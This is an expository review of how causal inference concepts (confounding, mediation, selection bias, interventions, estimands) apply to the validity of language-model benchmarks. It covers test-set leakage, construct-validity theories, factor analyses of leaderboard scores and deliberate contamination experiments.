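# Causal approaches to benchmark validity: how confounds, artifacts and leakage distort model evaluation

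## Benchmark scores and the causal terms used to question them

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and AI developers use benchmarks to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a benchmark as a test dataset and a metric that researchers treat as representing some task or ability. The dataset, which is separate from the training data, pairs each input with a desired output, and the metric turns the model's outputs into a number. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school arithmetic problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions in more than fifty subjects. In the simplest case, a tester gives the model every item, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and the score is the percentage right.

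People who read that a model scored 63% on a mathematics benchmark usually take the score as a sign that the model can do mathematics of that kind, including problems nobody has written yet, and that it does so better than a model that scored 58%. This inference matters because companies market new models with benchmark scores and, as Eriksson and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk.

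The capability is the ability that a benchmark's builders want to measure, and it cannot be observed directly. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the capability (researchers disagree about what validity requires, which the next section discusses). A model can reach 63% for other reasons, for instance because some of the answers were in its training data. Explaining a score therefore means identifying its causes, which cannot be done from scores alone. The general reason, given by Pearl (2009) in *Causal inference in statistics*, is that data from one set of conditions can show how variables are associated, but working out how they would change under other conditions also requires assumptions about what causes what.

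### A causal graph of a score

A causal graph records such assumptions. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that if A had been different, B or its probability would have been different too. Pearl stresses that the missing arrows are the stronger assumptions, because an arrow only allows for an influence of unknown size, while leaving one out asserts that there is none.

For a benchmark score, the variable at the end of the arrows is correctness on a single item. Six arrows point to it.

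Readers of benchmark scores have capability in mind. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) models capability as a latent factor, a hidden quantity reflected in several test results, each with some error. The paper also warns that a factor extracted statistically from scores can be a proxy for model scale.

The second arrow comes from exposure, meaning whether and how often the model encountered the item or its answer before or during the test. Leakage is any route by which the model gets information about the answers that it would not have in real use. Leakage through the training data is usually called contamination.

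Artifacts are features of the items that predict the answer without the ability being needed. The builders of a legal multiple-choice test described in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered their items until the model Haiku 4.5, shown the answer options but not the question, got only 20.4% right. GPT-5.6, which played no part in the filtering, then got 51.5% of the same items right with the question hidden. A model that uses such clues in place of the intended ability takes a shortcut. (A model that had memorised the items might also recognise them from their options, so a figure like this does not by itself separate artifacts from exposure.)

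Task format has its own causal effect on scores. In the same study, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% with the question hidden, three and a half points above the much larger DeepSeek R1. It used almost no information from the options. It answered "A" on 92% of the items, and "A" was correct on 29% of them.

The test setup can also affect a score. It includes the prompt, the limit on answer length and the method of extracting the answer. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), an audit of five open models, scored one multiple-choice benchmark twice, first from the probabilities the model gave to each option and then from the letter it wrote. It also reran GSM8K with a longer limit, which was necessary because a model that is cut off before it reaches its answer can fail a problem it is able to solve. The audit's conclusion held in both checks.

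Finally, the grader on open-ended tasks is often another language model. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a judge that favours long answers. A developer can raise the score from such a judge by making the model wordier.

The size of these influences can change over time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that how informative a score is depends on the benchmark's age, exposure and mix of difficulty, so a score of 63% may be less informative three years after the benchmark's publication than at publication.

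### The terms, applied to testing models

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Frauen and colleagues give an example from the routing of user queries. If a company sends its harder queries to its larger model, that model may look worse in the logs than the small one, because a query's difficulty affects both which model answers it and how good the answer is. The base model can also be a confounder when models are compared. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) analyzes leaderboard results for models that developers fine-tuned (trained further) from a few common base models. It treats the base model as a cause of every capability, so two skills can rise and fall together across a leaderboard without either one helping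 the other.

A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. Jin and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions may raise its mathematics score indirectly, because a correct solution often must follow a precise format. Instruction-following is then the mediator. An analyst who compares only models with equal instruction-following excludes this indirect effect and will underestimate the training's total effect. Whether to hold a variable fixed depends on whether it is a confounder or a mediator, and an analyst cannot tell them apart from correlations alone, because both correlate with the cause and the outcome. This is why Pearl insists that statistical methods alone can neither detect confounding nor correct it.

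Selection bias arises because only some items, models or results are included. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* treats it as a separate threat, which can distort a result even after an analyst has dealt with every confounder. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows how it enters benchmarks whose builders use models to filter the items. The builders of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, removed questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. If exactly four of the other seven models answer a question correctly, it is removed when the eighth model also gets it right and kept otherwise. Provided the same answers are used for filtering and scoring, a model's own vote can therefore never raise its score on the remaining questions, and it often lowers it. Li simulated panels of eight from stored results and compared each member's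 score with the score it would have had if an outside model had voted in its place. The models' abilities were the same throughout, but members lost 4.07 points on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench and 6.48 on MMLU. The loss on BigCodeBench shrank to 0.39 points with a panel of 96 models.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value instead of observing the value it happens to take. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). In a causal graph, this erases the arrows pointing into X, so its usual causes no longer affect it. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) intervenes on exposure by training two versions of the same model, each on the answers to a different half of the items. For each item, the experimenter therefore chooses which version sees the answer and which does not.

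A counterfactual is what would have happened if things had been different. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's memorisation of a text counterfactually, as its performance on the text after training on it minus the performance it would have had without that training. Only the first can be observed once the model has trained on the text. Researchers therefore estimate averages over groups of texts or items, and look for a comparable group they can use to estimate the unobserved performance.

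An estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article from sociology, urges researchers to state it in terms that do not depend on any statistical model. This is useful advice for benchmark research because studies of "contamination" often estimate different things. Lesci and colleagues estimate how much training on a batch of text at a given step changes, on average, how well the model later predicts that text. Opoku and Banahene estimate how much better a model does on the published wording of a question than on fresh rewordings with the same answer. The two estimates could be far apart for the same model and both be correct.

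Identification means showing that the estimand can be worked out from the available data under stated assumptions. It is separate from having a large enough sample. Frauen and colleagues explain that if the only evidence of quality comes from a judge that favours long answers, more judged examples give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. For memorisation, Lesci and colleagues show that comparing texts the model trained on with texts it did not is sound if the texts were assigned to the two groups at random. The comparison can fail if, for example, the developers removed duplicates only from the training set. They prefer to compare how much each group's results changed from just before the training step, which requires the weaker assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount on average.

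### Three questions about leakage

People who worry about leaked test items tend to conflate three questions: whether the model saw the item, how much seeing it changed the score, and what the score would have been if the model had not seen it.

Singh sharply distinguishes the first two. An item can be in the training data without changing the model's answer. A model can also learn a compact association that changes its answers even when no search of the training text finds a match. A developer with access to its whole training corpus could therefore largely determine which items it contains and still not know whether what the model learned from it changed the answers.

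The third question can be answered by arithmetic from the answers to the other two, if both are good. The score without leakage is the reported score minus the product of the share of items exposed and the average effect on those items. The average has to be taken over the exposed items because leaking other items could have a different effect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022), a glossary for epidemiologists, lists this average as the average treatment effect in the treated.

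These quantities are hard to measure in an outside audit. Opoku and Banahene split the gap between a model's accuracy on the published wording and on the rewordings into a part due to exposure and a part due to the rewording itself, which may have made the question a little harder or easier. An outside auditor observes only the sum. They bound the second part using questions that were never public and an assumption about how closely those questions resemble the benchmark. Even an exact estimate of the exposure part would miss anything the model remembers that helps it equally on both wordings, because that cancels in the subtraction. A score without leakage is also still not a measure of capability, because the other arrows in the graph remain.

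### A worked example

In an invented benchmark of 1,000 items, 200 leaked into a model's training data. The leaked items are easier than the rest, perhaps because websites copy easy questions more often. Without leakage, the model would get 75% of the leaked items and 56.25% of the other 800 right, for an overall score of 60%. Leakage raises its score on the leaked items by 15 percentage points.

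| | Leaked items (200) | Clean items (800) | All items (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without leakage | 150 (75%) | 450 (56.25%) | 600 (60%) |
| Correct as tested | 180 (90%) | 450 (56.25%) | 630 (63%) |

The reported score is 63%, three points too high. An analyst who sees only the bottom row would overestimate the effect of leakage by comparing leaked with unleaked items, even if she had a perfect list of which items leaked. The difference is 90% minus 56.25%, or 33.75 points, which is more than twice the true effect of 15. The other 18.75 points are the gap between the two groups before anything leaked (75% against 56.25%). Difficulty is the confounder because it affected which items leaked and also affects whether the model gets them right.

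She might instead drop the leaked items and score the model on the clean ones. That gives 56.25%, which is 3.75 points below the true score of 60% and further from it than the reported 63%. This is the same mistake, since subtracting 33.75 points on a fifth of the items from 63% also gives 56.25%. In Pearl's notation, she has computed the average score given that exposure happens to be zero, when she wanted the average score under do(exposure = 0).

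If she can measure difficulty, she can correct for this. Suppose half of the 1,000 items are easy and half are hard, and that 175 easy items and 25 hard ones leaked, which matches the totals in the table. Without leakage, the model would get 80% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones. If leakage adds 15 points in both groups, the model scores 95% on leaked easy items and 80% on clean ones, and 55% on leaked hard items and 40% on clean ones, so the comparison within each group gives the correct 15 points. Averaging the two clean scores with equal weight, because the full benchmark is half easy and half hard, gives 60%, the model's score without leakage.

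Adjusting for difficulty is enough only if difficulty is the only confounder. Singh mentions that exposed and unexposed items may also differ in format, popularity and related training material, and the table would not show these differences. The measure of difficulty must also be unaffected by the leak. If she rates items as easy because many models get them right, and those models trained on the same leaked answers, she will put some hard items in the easy group.

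The example also assumes that leaking one item does not raise scores on the others. Opoku and Banahene planted half of a set of arithmetic items in a model's training data and found that the benefit spread across the whole set. If that happened here, scores on the 800 clean items would also be inflated, and a comparison within each level of difficulty would underestimate the true effect.

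## Causal theories of benchmark validity

Removing the effect of leakage lowered the score in the invented example to 60%. Whether this corrected score measures mathematical ability depends on what it takes for a test to measure anything. Psychologists have debated this since the 1950s because they cannot observe intelligence or personality directly, just as AI researchers cannot directly observe a model's capabilities. Their debate produced three main accounts of validity, and under each one a benchmark's builders would need different evidence to show that the benchmark is valid.

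### Three accounts of validity

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, call a test valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. In a causal graph of a benchmark score, this means that "capability" names something real and that an arrow runs from it to correctness. The claim is that differences in reasoning ability, for example, cause models to score differently, not that reasoning ability produced any particular answer.

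The argument for this definition is that correlation is a poor substitute. Larger models tend to do better at both history questions and arithmetic, so a history quiz would rank a set of models in roughly the same order as an arithmetic test, even though it doesn't measure arithmetic. Correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. If ten models had exactly equal ability, their scores on a good benchmark would differ only by chance and would correlate with nothing, but the benchmark would still register the difference if a better model were added.

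The definition allows factors other than ability to affect the score, so a benchmark could satisfy it even if ability moved scores by two points and leaked answers moved them by twenty. To tell whether one model's five-point lead over another comes from ability, evaluators also need to know how large the other effects are.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea of construct validity in 1955. *Clarifying the concept of validity* recounts that they explained it through a nomological network, a theory linking an unobservable attribute to other attributes and to things researchers can measure. Researchers mostly test such a theory by checking correlations. The advantage is that they can start before anyone knows exactly what the attribute is or how to change it, and that their predictions can fail. The builders of a reasoning benchmark might predict that its scores will correlate strongly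 with scores on other reasoning benchmarks and less strongly with scores on tests of recall. If the scores did neither, the builders would have to rethink what they were measuring. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers quantify validity with such networks, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

Samuel Messick, whose view came to dominate educational testing, held that validity is a property of how people interpret and use test scores. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, contrasts this with Borsboom's view that validity is a property of the test itself. For Messick, a test's relevance to a particular setting and the social consequences of using it both bear on validity. This fits how people use benchmarks. Scores on a set of medical exam questions could be good evidence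 of which of two training runs went better, but poor evidence that a hospital can let the model advise patients. On Messick's view, each use needs its own argument. One objection is that someone could find excellent evidence for the interpretation "this test measures nothing", and that interpretation would then be valid even though the test is worthless.

Parts of each account can be accepted together because the accounts address partly different questions. The causal definition specifies what must be true for a benchmark to measure reasoning. Testing a network of predictions provides evidence for whether those conditions hold. Before acting on the score, a hospital or regulator also needs the argument Messick requires for that particular use.

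Published benchmarks often lack such evidence. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions covered phenomena on which researchers disagree, such as "harmlessness". This is a problem for the first condition of the causal definition, because nobody can check whether an attribute exists without knowing which attribute it is. The percentages are approximate, because reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

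### What correlations between benchmarks can show

Cronbach and Meehl's approach is the easiest to apply to models, because leaderboards supply scores for many models on the same benchmarks. Psychologists check such data for convergent validity, which means that a test's scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity, which means that they correlate less with scores on tests of different things.

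In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each set out to measure. They kept 48 after dropping those that barely separated the models and those whose results depended heavily on output format. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another, so the two groups did not measure distinguishable abilities. By contrast, rankings on safety benchmarks that set out to measure the same concept, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often correlated weakly and sometimes negatively.

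The researchers checked this against individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as the chance that a prediction ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. Using separate abilities improved accuracy by 0.016 on average when both benchmarks tested reasoning, and by 0.011 when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating two reasoning benchmarks.

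The largest improvement, 0.062, came from pairing tests of refusal with tests of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Desai and colleagues treat this as a sign that the two concepts are distinct, but a single disposition to refuse could produce the same pattern by raising one score and lowering the other. The shared-ability model cannot represent such a disposition because it assumes that an ability affects both scores in the same direction.

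Benchmarks can also agree because they are scored the same way. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared score format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers classified score format only by whether a language model did the grading, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept was slightly below zero.

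BBQ tests social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage does not say. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Together with the content of the questions, this is good evidence that reasoning affects the score. It does not rule out an effect of bias, because the models in the sample might differ more in reasoning than in bias.

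In all these comparisons, a shared cause such as model size can make separate skills correlate. Suppose two skills have no effect on each other, but both improve with model size, and each correlates at 0.7 with the logarithm of size. If size is the only thing connecting them, they will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. An analyst who sees only the scores could mistake this for a common ability. Shared training data has the same effect, since a model trained on more textbooks might improve at both chemistry and history. So does leakage, if the same websites contain the answers to several benchmarks. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the general dimension along which models differ.

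*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* measured how much of the agreement between task scores is associated with model size, using 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 once the analysis subtracted the score expected on each task for a model of that size. Size therefore accounts for part of the agreement, and the rest could come from a general ability or another common cause.

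If larger models reason better and score higher as a result, then reasoning is a mediator between size and score, and subtracting the effect of size also removes some of the effect of reasoning. The adjustment is useful for testing whether two skills are linked by more than size, but the adjusted score is not a purer measure of either skill.

### One cause or many

Researchers have used factor analysis to try to count the causes behind benchmark scores. The method explains the correlations among many tests by a smaller number of latent factors. Burnell and Hao (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

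The number and strength of the factors depend on choices that have little to do with the language models being tested. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that an ordinary analysis of the 19 tasks gave one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. The thesis's preferred statistical model adds language model size as a cause of the capabilities and transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%. It gave three sizeable factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But the transformation alone, without size, gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The dominant factor therefore seems to have disappeared because the scoring scale changed, and adding size as a cause contributed little.

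In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that two standard tests of validity can give opposite results on the same data. The data were scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, from a public leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning their tasks imitate paid professional work or multi-step use of software tools. Zhu asked whether these four measure anything that a general index of test performance misses.

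The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks have a separate factor. Zhu removed the part of each score that followed the model's release date, then kept only factors that explained more variation than factors in random data of the same shape. Only one factor remained, so there was no separate one for the economic benchmarks. For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. With linear methods, the three factors did slightly better, explaining 80.8% of the variation in the hidden scores, compared with 77.1% for the average.

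These results are compatible because, with only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be large to pass the structural test, while a small improvement is enough to pass the predictive one. The three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, so the information the average misses is not specific to economic work. The finding is fragile, however, since the advantage reversed when Zhu used decision-tree prediction methods, although these fitted the data less well.

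This study uses release date where the thesis uses model size, because companies rarely publish the size of their leading models. First-factor scores followed release date fairly closely (R² of 0.505). Newer models have better training methods and more data, but their developers have also had longer to encounter the benchmarks. Removing the date trend lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points (interval −5.3 to 32.7). Zhu notes that the removed part includes real progress, and that a leaderboard cannot provide the comparison needed to separate that progress from exposure to the benchmarks.

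Some scores may have no single cause. Economists compute socio-economic status from income, education and similar facts, but socio-economic status does not cause a person's income. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not correlate. Bean and colleagues found that the phenomenon was treated as a composite in 61.2% of benchmarks. One example is an "agentic capability" that includes recognising what a user wants and producing structured output. The causal definition applies to each component of such a composite, and the total is a summary whose weights somebody chose. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the components separately.

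More detailed data would help with some of these problems. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU with 72 models from after June 2024 on the harder MMLU-Pro. The newer models scored markedly higher, which could be because they were better or because questions had leaked, and the total scores can't show which. The paper proposes that developers publish the response to every item so that others can see which items produce a gain. However, item-level data cannot replace causal assumptions, because model size and training data affect individual answers as well as totals.

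### Inferring which capability affects which

Jin and colleagues try to infer a causal order among factors, as well as count them. They started from 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, each with scores on six benchmarks, and identified the base model for 3,360 of them. Three dimensions captured almost all the variation in scores. These dimensions were nearly identical across models fine-tuned from five common base models, but differed for those built on Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Pooling all the models would therefore have mixed effects of the base model with relations between capabilities.

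Their model has two parts. In the first, a model's benchmark scores x are a fixed linear mixture of its hidden capabilities z, written x = Gz, and the mixture G is the same for every base model. In the second, each capability is a weighted sum of the capabilities that come before it in a causal order, plus a source of variation of its own:

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ + εᵢ

The method works because the weights w can differ between base models. Within a single family, many combinations of mixture and causal order fit the scores equally well. If the weights change from one family to the next while the mixture and the order stay the same, far fewer combinations fit all the families. An algorithm tries the possible arrangements and keeps the one that comes closest to satisfying the assumptions.

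For four base models (two Llama and two Qwen), this analysis produced a chain in which general ability affects instruction-following, which in turn affects mathematical ability. The first capability corresponds to general reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the second to IFEval, and the third to the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

The link from instruction-following to mathematics is the better supported of the two. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models as a check, the first capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction-following, which casts doubt on the link between those two. The second and third capabilities kept their meaning. But the third is almost identical to the MATH score, so the analysis supports an effect on that score more clearly than an effect on mathematical ability.

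The researchers also excluded a fifth base model, Qwen2-7B, because the causal model fitted better without it. Holding the base model fixed removes only one common cause. If some developers fine-tune on a mixture of instructions and mathematics problems, both skills will rise together in their models even if neither affects the other. The analysis largely rules out this possibility by assuming that each capability's own source of variation is nearly independent of the others.

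### Changing a capability on its own

An intervention could test such a link, and in principle it could also test the causal definition of validity. An experimenter would improve a model's reasoning ability, change nothing else and see whether its scores rose. Psychologists cannot do this with people, and although AI researchers can retrain a model, they cannot change its reasoning alone. If they train it on a million worked proofs, it may reason better, learn more facts, become familiar with the format of test questions and see some of the test items. A higher score would then show that the training worked, but not which of these changes was responsible.

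Jin and colleagues came up against this when they tested their own chain. They fine-tuned four base models on about 500 examples of instructions, with these results:

| Base model | IFEval, before and after | MATH (hardest level), before and after | BIG-Bench Hard, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% | 46% → 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% | 54% → 55% |
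| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% | 61% → 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% | 53% → 52% |

After training on instructions rather than mathematics problems, the two Qwen models gained five and three points in mathematics, the Llama model did not improve, and the Gemma model lost a point. This gives some support for the link between instruction-following and mathematics, at least in Qwen models, where the leaderboard analysis had also found the larger effect. The gains on IFEval are harder to interpret because the training examples came from IFEval itself. The experiment therefore changed both exposure to the benchmark and instruction-following, and the table cannot separate their effects.

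Jin and colleagues accept that gains on MATH may also partly reflect better instruction-following, such as correctly formatted answers, rather than better mathematics. Fine-tuning on mathematics often makes a model worse at other tasks, so raising mathematical ability alone is harder still, and they leave open how to do it.

It is therefore unsettled whether "reasoning ability" is a separate attribute of models. The evidence for it would be stronger if several quite different kinds of training, with different formats and different chances of leakage, all raised scores on the same wide range of reasoning tests. Improved reasoning would then be a simpler explanation than a different side effect for each kind of training.

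In the meantime, benchmark builders can address the other causes of a score. Experimenters can alter the items instead of the model, an approach with its own formal theory of artifacts. Bean and colleagues recommend directly measuring the skills that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require a specific output format. Their builders could test formatting separately and let models retry after a formatting error. If a reasoning test depends on background facts, builders could first ask the model for those facts and then adjust for the ones it lacks. Neither step shows that reasoning affects the score, but each removes a rival explanation.

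### From the test to its use

Even if a benchmark does measure a capability, people usually want to know how a model will do on their own tasks. In causal inference, transportability means that a result from one setting can be carried over to another, under stated assumptions about how the two differ. The simplest case involves a difference in the mix of tasks, as in this invented example:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Benchmark (80% easy) | Actual use (30% easy) |
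|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 55% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 76% | 66% |

Model A wins on the benchmark and loses in use by eleven points. Nothing is wrong with any of the answers, and the scores respond to ability in both models. A user who knows the mix of her own tasks can work out the right-hand column from the first two by weighting each success rate by how often that type of task comes up:

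P\*(correct) = Σ P(correct | z) P\*(z)

Here z is the type of task, the sum runs over all types, and the star marks quantities that refer to actual use.

The calculation is correct only if the success rate on each type of task is the same in the test as in use. The types must therefore capture every difference between the two settings that affects success. The benchmark must also contain every type that occurs in use. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Language models struggle with large numbers, but a benchmark made of AIME questions has no such problems to reweight for a user who needs to solve them.

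Most benchmark builders have not collected the information this calculation needs. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the same review used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined range of tasks. Another 12.3% relied entirely on datasets already at hand, and 27% did so in part. A user of such a benchmark has no good way to tell which mix of tasks its score describes.

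Interactive tests add another difference between the settings. Many benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks over several steps, use a language model to play the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a comparison of these simulated customers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Agents also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. The type of customer would therefore have to be part of z, and a benchmark that uses only one simulated customer provides no data on other types.

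Caban proposes expressing losses of this kind as a single number by multiplying the validity of the tasks, the simulation and the grading. If these are 70%, 80% and 75%, the overall validity is at most 42%. Caban presents the formula as a rule of thumb, and it is a useful reminder that errors can compound. But it cannot show whether the benchmark score is too high or too low for a user's purposes, which the weighted calculation can do when its conditions hold.

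Leakage violates the first condition. A model that has memorised an arithmetic item will succeed on it more often than on a new problem of the same type and difficulty, so reweighting by type carries the inflated success rate into the prediction. To correct the prediction, the user would need to know how much exposure raised the success rate on each type of task.

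## Experiments that put test material into training data

Researchers can measure how much exposure raises a model's success rate by leaking test items on purpose. They add some of the items to the training data, train the model, and compare its scores on the leaked items with its scores on the others. In the worked example of 1,000 items, picking the 200 leaked items at random would have removed difficulty as a confounder, because difficulty could not have affected which items leaked. The model would have got about 60% of each group right without leakage, so a 15-point effect would have appeared as a gap of about 15 points instead of 33.75.

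Random choice also balances format, popularity and unmeasured differences between items, but only on average. With groups of 200 and 800 items, chance alone would often make one group three or four points easier than the other. Experimenters therefore use thousands of items or test the same item with and without exposure.

Even researchers who know exactly what the training data contains can misjudge its effect if they don't control the contents themselves. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, generated artificial languages from automata, simple machines that emit strings of symbols with fixed probabilities. They trained language models on the strings and tested how well the models learned a pattern at different frequencies. In one version the frequency varied naturally between automata, and in the other the researchers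 set the exact number of occurrences. The two versions gave different results in all three settings. In one setting the trend reversed, because automata that rarely produce a pattern also tend to differ in structure.

### LeakScale: the same item with and without exposure

Singh built the LeakScale items so that ability could not help. Each item asks a model to complete an SQL database query or a short Python function by picking one of four values. The right value depends on a private association, an arbitrary pairing of one value with a meaningless key printed in the task. In an invented example, a task asks for all records above some threshold, shows the key "K-7731" and offers the values 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the private association pairs K-7731 with 7. The task doesn't reveal this pairing, so even an excellent programmer could only guess.

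A program inserts the chosen value into the code, and the answer counts as correct if the code gives the right output on every hidden test case. Before testing any model, Singh ran all four values for each task and kept only the tasks where one value passed every case and each of the other three failed at least a quarter of the cases.

The experiment used 2,048 task families, half in SQL and half in Python. (A family is one task in three wordings.) Singh split each half into two arms of 512, balanced for the type of program and the position of the correct value, and trained two adapters per model and programming language. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Adapter A trained on the pairings for arm A, adapter B on those for arm B, and both on the same unrelated material. Every family therefore has an exposed result from one adapter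 and an unexposed result from the other, and the estimand is the average difference between them:

τ = (1/N) Σ_f (Ȳ_f,exposed − Ȳ_f,unexposed)

N is the 1,024 families in one programming language, and Ȳ is the share of 16 attempts at a family that were correct. Difficulty cannot confound this comparison because each subtraction uses the same family on both sides. Any benefit from getting used to the answer format also cancels because both adapters have it.

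| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect (points) | Effect, reworded task | Effect, restructured task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

Every effect in the table has a 95% interval that excludes zero. The unexposed scores are at the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which is good evidence that the answers can't be inferred from the tasks themselves. The exposed scores are also low. If a model either recalls a value or guesses, a score of 35.67% means it recalls about 14% of the values.

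An effect of 3 to 11 points is modest given how intensively the adapters trained. They saw each pairing 64 times, 32 times in each of two formats, after pretraining (the main phase of training, on general text). A stray web page in a pretraining corpus is a much weaker exposure. The effects also depend on settings that Singh fixed in advance. The adapters ran at a scale of 0.28 to 0.44, where zero switches an adapter off. The temperature, which makes a model's choices more random as it rises, was 0.7 in three cases and 1.8 in the fourth. The experiment is strong evidence that exposure can change a score, but it does not estimate how much leakage adds to scores on ordinary benchmarks.

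Singh trained only one adapter per arm for each model and language, so the intervals reflect variation among families but not among training runs. A second run might give a somewhat different effect. Each adapter also trained on all 512 families in its arm together, and the families could have interfered with one another. The experiment therefore measures the effect of leaking half a benchmark at once, which may differ from the effect of leaking a single item.

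### Whole copies of a test in pretraining

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, leaked a complete test with worked solutions, and did so from the start of training. The test was MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters (adjustable weights) on educational web text mixed with anywhere from 0 to 3,162 copies of the test. The total amount of text stayed the same for models of a given size, so extra copies replaced other text. The models then wrote out solutions, and a program checked the final answers. (An earlier version of that program accepted only about 70% of the benchmark's own reference solutions, until the researchers found the bug and worked with its developers to fix it.)

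Models with ten or fewer copies of the test in their training data scored close to models trained without it, which could solve almost none of the test. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to near its maximum. The same number of copies raised accuracy more in larger models.

A hundred copies is a very large amount of test material for models this small. The test is about 1.4 million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model processes), and the 344-million-parameter model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens. 100 copies therefore made up 2% of its training text, and 3,162 copies about 64%. The smallest model trained on a tenth as much text, so 100 copies made up about a fifth of it. The threshold number of copies is therefore unlikely to be the same for other models.

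The researchers also measured the loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the text of the correct solution. They fitted a curve to the losses of models of different sizes:

L = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

C is the computing power used in training, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. Without leakage, the estimate of E was 3.594. Almost all the models trained on the test had a lower loss than this, even with a single copy. Taken literally, this means one copy reduced the loss more than unlimited computing power would have without leakage. But the estimate extrapolates a curve from five small models trained on web text, and the same single copy left accuracy near zero. Whether one copy matters therefore depends on whether the outcome is the probability of the text or the number of problems solved.

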